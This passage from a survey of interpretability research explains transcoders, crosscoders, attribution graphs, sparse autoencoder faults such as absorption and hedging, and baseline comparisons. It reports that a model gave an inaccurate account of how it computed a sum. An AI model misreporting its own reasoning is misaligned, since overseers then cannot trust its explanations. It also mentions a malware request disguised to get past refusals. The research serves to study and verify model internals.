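$$\begin{aligned} z &= \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_d z + b_d\\ \text{loss} &= \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \end{aligned}$$

If feature $i$ has decoder vector $d_i$ and a feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_j$, then the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ at the same token is

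$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 always contributes 2. Researchers can therefore read potential connections from the weights alone. Multiplying $e_j$ by the token embeddings also shows which tokens would activate the feature most directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski".

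Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could understand a feature from its connections without seeing any text that activates it. In one of these blind tests, the connections led back to a semicolon, a year just before it, a surname and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and its strongest examples, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this. Because they guessed before seeing these examples, the result is less vulnerable to confirmation bias than most interpretations of features.

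Transcoders seemed no worse than SAEs in other respects. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs at the same sparsity, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

### Crosscoders

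Features are also hard to trace through many layers. If a feature stays in the residual stream for ten layers, ten separate SAEs will each find a copy of it, and the resulting circuit will consist largely of the feature activating itself. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which SAEs turn three features into 13.

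A crosscoder learns a single set of features for several layers. If $a^l$ is the activation at layer $l$, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_l W_e^l a^l + b_e\Bigr), \qquad \hat a^l = W_d^l f + b_d^l$$

Each crosscoder feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer, so it can keep its meaning while its direction changes from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that these directions drifted considerably in an 18-layer model. The crosscoder described the whole model with far fewer active features than separate SAEs did, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

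The same design can compare two models by learning features for both at once, but the results turned out to be harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the features found in only one of the models tend to be active often and to have several meanings.

### How to build an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic combined these ideas in a method for tracing how a model arrives at a single token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

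$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_e^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell} z^{\ell'}$$

Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model had 10 million features and matched the original's top token on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

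The replacement model agrees with the original on only half of these prompts, which is too few for it to explain any given answer, so the researchers adjust it to each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation layers, and hold both fixed. They also record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as an error node. The adjusted model has exactly the same activations and output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

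With attention and normalisation fixed, the influence of one feature on another is linear. The strength of the connection from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every path from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The connections into a feature add up to its input. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from Texas features, 2 from features that promote capitals and −0.5 from an error node. Its input is 4.5, and if this exceeds its threshold, its activation is 4.5 too. Error nodes affect later features, but the graph can't explain where they come from.

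Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of each connection and rescale them so that those into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled connections, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers keep the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces how much the graph explains by about 20%, measured by the share of influence that doesn't come from errors or discarded nodes. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand.

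The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in that model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on features before that layer. Changes in the model's output are better evidence because the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

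### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin".

The graph contains two main paths. On one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. On the other, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin", and both also raise the logit of "Austin" directly. Some connections also run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. According to the graph, the model therefore reasons in two steps and uses a memorised association at the same time.

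The researchers grouped the features before testing them. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals but hardly changed the Texas features. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model answer with something other than a capital.

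The researchers also changed the intermediate step from Texas to California. They took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that later parts of the model use the represented state to find the capital. Some replacements that were not US states also worked but needed stronger activation, and the researchers suspect that these replacements fit the circuit less well.

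*ADAG* (2026) cites findings for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that are very similar to those for Claude's two-step circuit. It uses the capitals task to test software that automatically groups and labels the parts of a graph. Researchers can make their own graphs of popular open-weight models with a library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The *circuit-tracer* package supports both graphs and interventions.

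### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyme before it begins a line, even though it writes one token at a time. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two lines. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the second line, as a step towards the planned ending.

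Suppressing the features for "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

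The graph for 36 + 59 has one path that estimates the sum and another that computes its last digit. On the second path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's description of its own reasoning can therefore be wrong even for simple sums.

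### Where the graphs fail

These examples were selected from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Reconstruction errors are one reason circuit tracing can fail to explain a model's behaviour. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller research model. In one example, the model refused a malware request that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the cause of the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

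A replacement model can also be accurate while using different mechanisms from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but it hid how features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened one another, which may be how the original model works. To measure such discrepancies, the group made the same changes to the original model and the adjusted replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

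The graphs show only active features, but a feature's inactivity may be what matters. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. The group found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A graph of a Jordan prompt alone would not have revealed it.

Generalising from one prompt to all prompts is also difficult. Transcoder weights don't depend on the prompt, but with millions of features, many pairs that are never active together still have large weights between them. Ameisen and colleagues could filter out some of this interference by using data on which features occur together. A serious drawback is that the filter also discards connections through which one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active.

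Compute is a smaller obstacle. The group estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor.

### Why heads attend where they do

Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For some prompts, this leaves out the whole explanation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt", the graph shows only that "Sally" features at the earlier position promote "Sally" as the next word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is less informative than the 2021 account of induction heads.

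Kamath and colleagues addressed this in July 2025 with QK attributions, the pairwise splitting of attention scores that they also used to study induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If an SAE writes the residual stream at the query position $t$ and the key position $s$ as sums of features, the score becomes

$$\sum_{i,j} f_i^{(t)} f_j^{(s)}\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

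up to a constant factor. For example, if the two features have activations of 2 and 3 and the matrix product is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

To find the heads worth explaining, the group calculated how much each head contributes to a connection in the graph. This is difficult with transcoders because features several layers apart can interact through an enormous number of sequences of heads. The group therefore used residual-stream SAEs at every layer, so that each connection passes through at most one layer of heads. However, this makes connections through MLPs nonlinear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied, a problem that transcoders had solved. The group also tried multi-token transcoders, which replace attention layers as well, but their errors accumulated from layer to layer.

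The method filled in several gaps. For example, one prompt offered three possible years for the end of the Second World War. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of the "B" in the question. QK attributions showed that the relevant heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features. Intervening on these features at the different options confirmed that the model uses them to choose. The group could not determine how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the earlier steps.

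When the model had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and others did so if they clashed. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

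Kamath and colleagues also found a small set of heads that turn "small" into "large" when the prompt asks for an opposite. Suppressing features for "opposite" at the query position made the model suggest synonyms of "small" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar circuit in a model that had been trained further to make its attention sparse. Features for "large" and "opposite" determine where a few heads attend, and the output matrices of those heads convert "large" into "small".

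Other work looks for descriptions that hold beyond a single prompt. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) expresses an attention head's inputs and output as sums of features, to describe the head by rules that connect the two. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to work out how SAE features affect attention in the next layer. It looks for features that direct attention to a small set of keys and for features that attract attention from many queries.

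The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a high score alone doesn't explain why a head attends to a position. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers the scores of the other names. QK attributions include these negative contributions, but in 2025 Kamath and colleagues still had to find the important ones by hand.

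## Whether dictionary features are stable units (2023–2026)

Circuit tracing treats latents as the parts of a model's computation, which makes sense only if an SAE finds the model's own features rather than one of many convenient descriptions of its activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be split into simpler ones. If SAEs found canonical units, dictionaries of different sizes or from different training runs should largely agree. They agree only partly, and researchers dispute whether better training would fix this.

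### Splitting and composition

A latent splits when several more specific latents replace it in a larger dictionary. For instance, the base64 latent that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 split into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

Feature splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with capital "L". Both latents are easy to find, and together they still cover the concept of starting with the letter L.

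Small dictionaries lack some of the information in larger ones and represent other information more coarsely. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on GPT-2 small. If adding a latent to a smaller dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, the latent supplies missing information. If the error rises, the dictionary already represented that information and now represents it twice. Latents from the larger dictionary tended to lower the error if their cosine similarity to every vector in the smaller one was below 0.7. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

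Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Smith's example of coloured shapes suggests that the sparsity objective is the reason. An SAE can represent a blue square with one "blue square" latent instead of separate "blue" and "square" latents, so the objective favours combinations even when colour and shape are independent.

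To try to take such combinations apart, the group then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of an ordinary SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

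This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries often have recognisable parts, but weaker evidence about the language model. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors. A model could also use "Einstein" as a single unit whose direction happens to lie near those for Germany and physics.

### Absorption

Absorption is more harmful than ordinary splitting because the general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs where it should. For example, a "starts with L" latent may not activate on "lion" because a more specific "lion" latent also supplies the "starts with L" direction.

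A short calculation shows why training rewards this. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $a$ is the direction for "starts with L" and $b$ is the direction for everything else about lions. The activation is $a$ for most L words and $a+b$ for "lion". One SAE could have dictionary vectors $a$ and $b$, with the same vectors as encoder rows. Another could have dictionary vectors $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, with encoder rows $a-b$ and $\sqrt{2}\,b$.

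| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with L" latent on other L words | 1 | 1 |
| "Starts with L" latent on "lion" | 1 | 0 |
| "Lion" latent on "lion" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of latents on "lion" (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents on "lion" (L0) | 2 | 1 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the one with absorption has a lower penalty. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but absorption still frees one of its $k$ places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, so training can move towards absorption gradually. In toy models, they saw weak absorption even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

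They found a real case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on " short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly as the general latent usually did. Switching it off made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its vector, so the "short" latent was carrying the missing first-letter information.

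The group found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. No SAE latent matched the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the same first-letter task. The true absorption rate is probably higher than measured, because the test counts only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. First letters are an unusually clear-cut hierarchy, so the rates may differ for other concepts.

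Absorption makes it risky to conclude anything from an inactive latent, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn. A latent for deception might respond to most deceptive text but stay off on cases covered by a more specific latent. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would miss these gaps.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, and Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues tried to improve them further in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026). They replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." to break up words that usually occur together. On a scale where 100 means no absorption, the score for very sparse SAEs rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. Masking sometimes made the score slightly worse for less sparse SAEs on Gemma, which already had little absorption.

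### Hedging

A smaller dictionary causes a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature picks up part of the other.

For example, suppose that a dictionary has a latent for music but none for jazz, that a fifth of texts about music are about jazz, and that both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If the latent represents only music, the squared error is 0 on most music texts and 1 on those about jazz, for an average of 0.2. If its vector also includes 0.2 of the jazz direction, the error is 0.04 on most music texts and 0.64 on jazz texts, for an average of 0.16. The loss is lower even though the latent no longer reconstructs any music text exactly. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the latent is active on the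 same texts in both cases.

In a toy experiment with these proportions, the latent's similarity to the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the first. When two features tended to exclude each other, the latent picked up a negative amount of the missing feature. When the two were independent, the latent was correct, although the decoder's bias absorbed some of the missing feature.

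Measuring hedging in real models is harder because nobody knows the true features. The researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their vectors should move as the new latents take over the features that had been mixed into them. They measured how far the old vectors moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the result for random vectors. As a control, they trained a copy of the SAE on the same text without the extra latents.

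On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined with size but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. Changing a dictionary's size therefore reduces one fault but worsens the other, at least over this range. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off within a single dictionary, because their inner levels are small dictionaries and hedge more. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by adjusting each level's weight in the loss, but neither fault disappeared.

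### Different seeds, different latents

Unlike dictionary size, the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights is not a deliberate choice, and it shouldn't affect which features the SAE learns if there is one correct set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the dictionary vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

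Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, had only 42% of their latents in common. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the latents not shared between SAEs were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in another SAE was unrelated. Each training run therefore misses some features that a person would recognise.

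Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) shows that stretching the activations along some directions can change which features an SAE finds, even though the stretching is reversible.

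A simple count of shared latents probably overstates the problem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear under another seed, across several models and types of SAE. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

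However, groups of the unstable latents spanned the same low-dimensional subspaces in different runs, though with different individual vectors, so they were not just noise. For example, two SAEs can learn the same plane but represent it with different pairs of directions. Where this happens, the subspace is a better unit of analysis than any single latent.

### Circles, curves and unexplained error

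Some subspaces have a structure that no single direction can capture. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Leask and colleagues note that in GPT-2, the circle of days comes from a cluster of SAE latents acting together.

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle and Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The horizontal direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, and every other direction has similar ambiguities or gives unequal steps between days. With both coordinates, each step forward by a day is the same rotation. An SAE can assign a latent to each day and reconstruct the activations well, but the list of seven latents doesn't show that Sunday comes just before Monday.

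*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), from Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line and represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Individual latents respond to overlapping ranges of the count, so each covers only part of the curve. Attention heads rotate the curve to compare the count with the line width. This operation is much easier to describe for the whole curve than latent by latent.

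Such structures may partly explain why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose suggest that each SAE might approximate a nonlinear feature with a different set of linear directions.

They may also contribute to the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct, which researchers call dark matter. Engels and colleagues found in another 2024 study that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of this error, so SAEs leave out considerable structure. Some of the error does not break down into linear features, which suggests that larger dictionaries of the same kind might never remove that part. Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 also had an error term that did not shrink with dictionary size.

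### The case for atomic features

Most of this evidence seems to count against a single correct dictionary. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that we should expect much of it if true features exist and current dictionaries are too small to hold them all.

Their theory is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ atomic features, whose directions are distinct enough for the features to be recoverable. If enough different combinations of features occur, a dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least $K$ vectors for some activations. If it has fewer than $M$ vectors, it must use at least $2K$ for some activations. If it has $M$ vectors and never uses more than $K$ at once, its vectors must be the atomic features themselves.

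For example, someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save effort by coining one word for both. To mention a tree alone, they would then need that word plus another meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better over a wide range of scenes.

Real SAEs have too few latents and only approximate the activations, so the theory's main result concerns dictionaries with $m<M$ latents. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. Under certain conditions on the data, the dictionary approximately recovers every feature for which

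$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the total frequency of the features for which a dictionary of size $m$ would have no room, even if it held the $m$ most common ones. It shrinks as $m$ grows, so larger dictionaries should recover a growing share of the list, starting from the top. The SAE must also allow the right number of active latents and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss.

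This guarantee is weak because, if frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of $m$. For 131,072 latents, that is on the order of 360 features, up to an unknown constant. SAEs recovered a much larger share in the team's simulations.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually for search. The tests used TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

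If dictionary features are stable units, features in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the dictionary vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs, at a similarity of at least 0.7. When the researchers compared activations instead, 60% had a match for the Gemini model and 66% for the other model.

Dictionaries trained on different texts should also overlap. Across pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents, 26–59% of the vectors matched. Usually about 1% of principal components matched, and never more than 15%. Similarity between the datasets is therefore unlikely to fully explain the overlap between SAEs.

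The most surprising prediction is that general features lost to splitting should return in even larger dictionaries. The team checked this with prefixes. The figures show how often the best latent for words starting with "a" was active on words with three longer prefixes:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

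The researchers explain the dip by comparing latents to molecules made of atomic features. A very small SAE learns one latent for the whole family. A larger one learns a latent for each combination of the general feature and a specific one, so no latent covers every case. Only an SAE with enough latents for all the features separates the general feature from the specific ones.

The SAEs also differed in sparsity. The largest had 128 active latents per text, and the two smaller ones had 32. The dip disappeared when the team raised the smaller SAEs to 128. The general latent may therefore have failed mainly because the SAE was too sparse, which fits the calculation for "lion".

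The theory is easier to reconcile with the seed results than it first appears, because the 70% and 30% figures measure different things. The 70% figure measures how well the latents of a small dictionary, which tend to be for common features, survive in larger ones. Paulo and Belrose's 30% comes from comparing two large dictionaries in full, including their rarest latents. The theory predicts agreement on common features and allows disagreement on rare ones. Paulo and Belrose did find that the most frequently active latents appeared under every seed, but some other frequent latents appeared under only one.

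Peng and colleagues also reply to the evidence on curved representations, showing that ordinary features can produce a curve if their activations are correlated, and that small sets of latents recover such shapes for dates and colours. This makes circles compatible with the theory, but it doesn't show that the latents are the better description, since a model that adds days by rotating a circle may use the circle as a unit.

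### What would follow, and for which models

If the theory is right, many faults of current SAEs are temporary, and researchers should train larger dictionaries with more active latents. They would also have less need for special designs such as Matryoshka SAEs. Different models might even share atomic features. Between the largest dictionaries for the two embedding models, about 11,000 latents had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more. That is a substantial number, but only about 8% of each dictionary.

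A complete list of features would still be far away. Dictionaries recover common features first, so a rare feature that matters for safety could be among the last to appear. The theory also barely covers dictionaries with more latents than atomic features, where an SAE could use the extra latents for combinations such as "blue square".

It is unknown whether the results carry over to generative models. An embedding model's output summarises a finished text. The residual stream of a generative model also has to hold intermediate results for later layers and information about the next token, and these may not break down in the same way. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. They predict that the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet were too sparse. This would explain why latents for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks had vectors similar to the Golden Gate Bridge latent's,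 since each would contain a shared feature for the area.

The evidence from generative models is less encouraging. In Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about 65,000 latents had more absorption than those with 16,000. This is consistent with the theory if both sizes fall within the dip, but confirming that would require testing a larger, less sparse SAE on the same model.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each latent's dominance (its average share of the total activation on an input) in hundreds of SAEs on several families of language models. Although the dictionaries had thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active ones accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. The most dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret than the rest and more redundant, meaning that other latents had nearly the same dictionary vector.

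Standard evaluations miss this because they weight every latent equally, so thousands of clear but minor latents can hide a few confusing ones that contribute much more. Sparser SAEs also tended to have more dominant latents, including in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design on GPT-2 small.

These findings fit poorly with the atomic theory, which implies that an SAE should recover the most common features first. However, a dominant feature is not necessarily a common one, and excessive sparsity could be responsible here too. The findings also show a limit of the persistence test. A blend of several concepts could recur in every larger dictionary and still count as a match, so a latent can be stable without being atomic.

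## Tests against simple and random baselines (2025–2026)

Because a language model's true features are unknown, researchers have to test SAEs indirectly. They can check whether an SAE does a practical job better than a simpler method, and whether its scores fall when parts of the SAE or the model being studied are random. Few studies before 2025 made such comparisons with strong baselines. SAEs did poorly in most of the comparisons from 2025 and 2026, and these studies also showed that several standard measures of SAE quality are unreliable.

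### Steering and concept detection

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs with more than a dozen other methods for detecting concepts and steering models. The tests used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers of each. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the published labels of the SAE's latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained it.

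In the detection task, a method had to recognise the concept in new passages, some of which used a related word in a different sense. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

In the steering task, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

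$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
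| Word counts | 0.914 | |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a simple steering method, had mostly failed in Templeton and colleagues' case studies, where it had only a few examples. With 144 examples, it did better than the SAEs on both tasks.

Much of the SAEs' weakness in detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to choose the latent, its AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which was about as good as counting words. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering, so the latent that best detects a concept isn't necessarily good at producing it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels favoured individual tokens over abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the poor results. Prompting is also hard to beat because developers train chat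 models to follow instructions.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that SAEs steer much better when researchers choose and label the latents more carefully. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. They would label a latent "baseball" if it was active on many of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few of the tokens in other posts. They ignored rare tags, filtered out latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

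On several of the sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, although the gap had mostly closed on whether the concept was present. Steering with the latents therefore brought in the right subject but harmed the rest of the answer more than prompting did. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage".

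Wu and colleagues needed a latent for each concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could pick the best matches from many latents and tags. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good one for whatever concept a user needs.

Wang and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability scores with steering performance in 90 SAEs. According to Jørgensen and Hansen's summary, they found some correlation, most clearly in JumpReLU SAEs with few active latents. In Jørgensen and Hansen's own experiments, the number of active latents made little difference to steering.

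### Probes built from latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), released a month after AxBench, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested detection on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data was poor, because if latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

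For each task, the probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the original activations and four other standard classifiers. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

With many SAEs to choose from, one will often beat the baselines on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the researchers tried several methods, picked the one that did best on validation data, and then tested it on new data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the results.

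With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. They also did not beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

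For example, one task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

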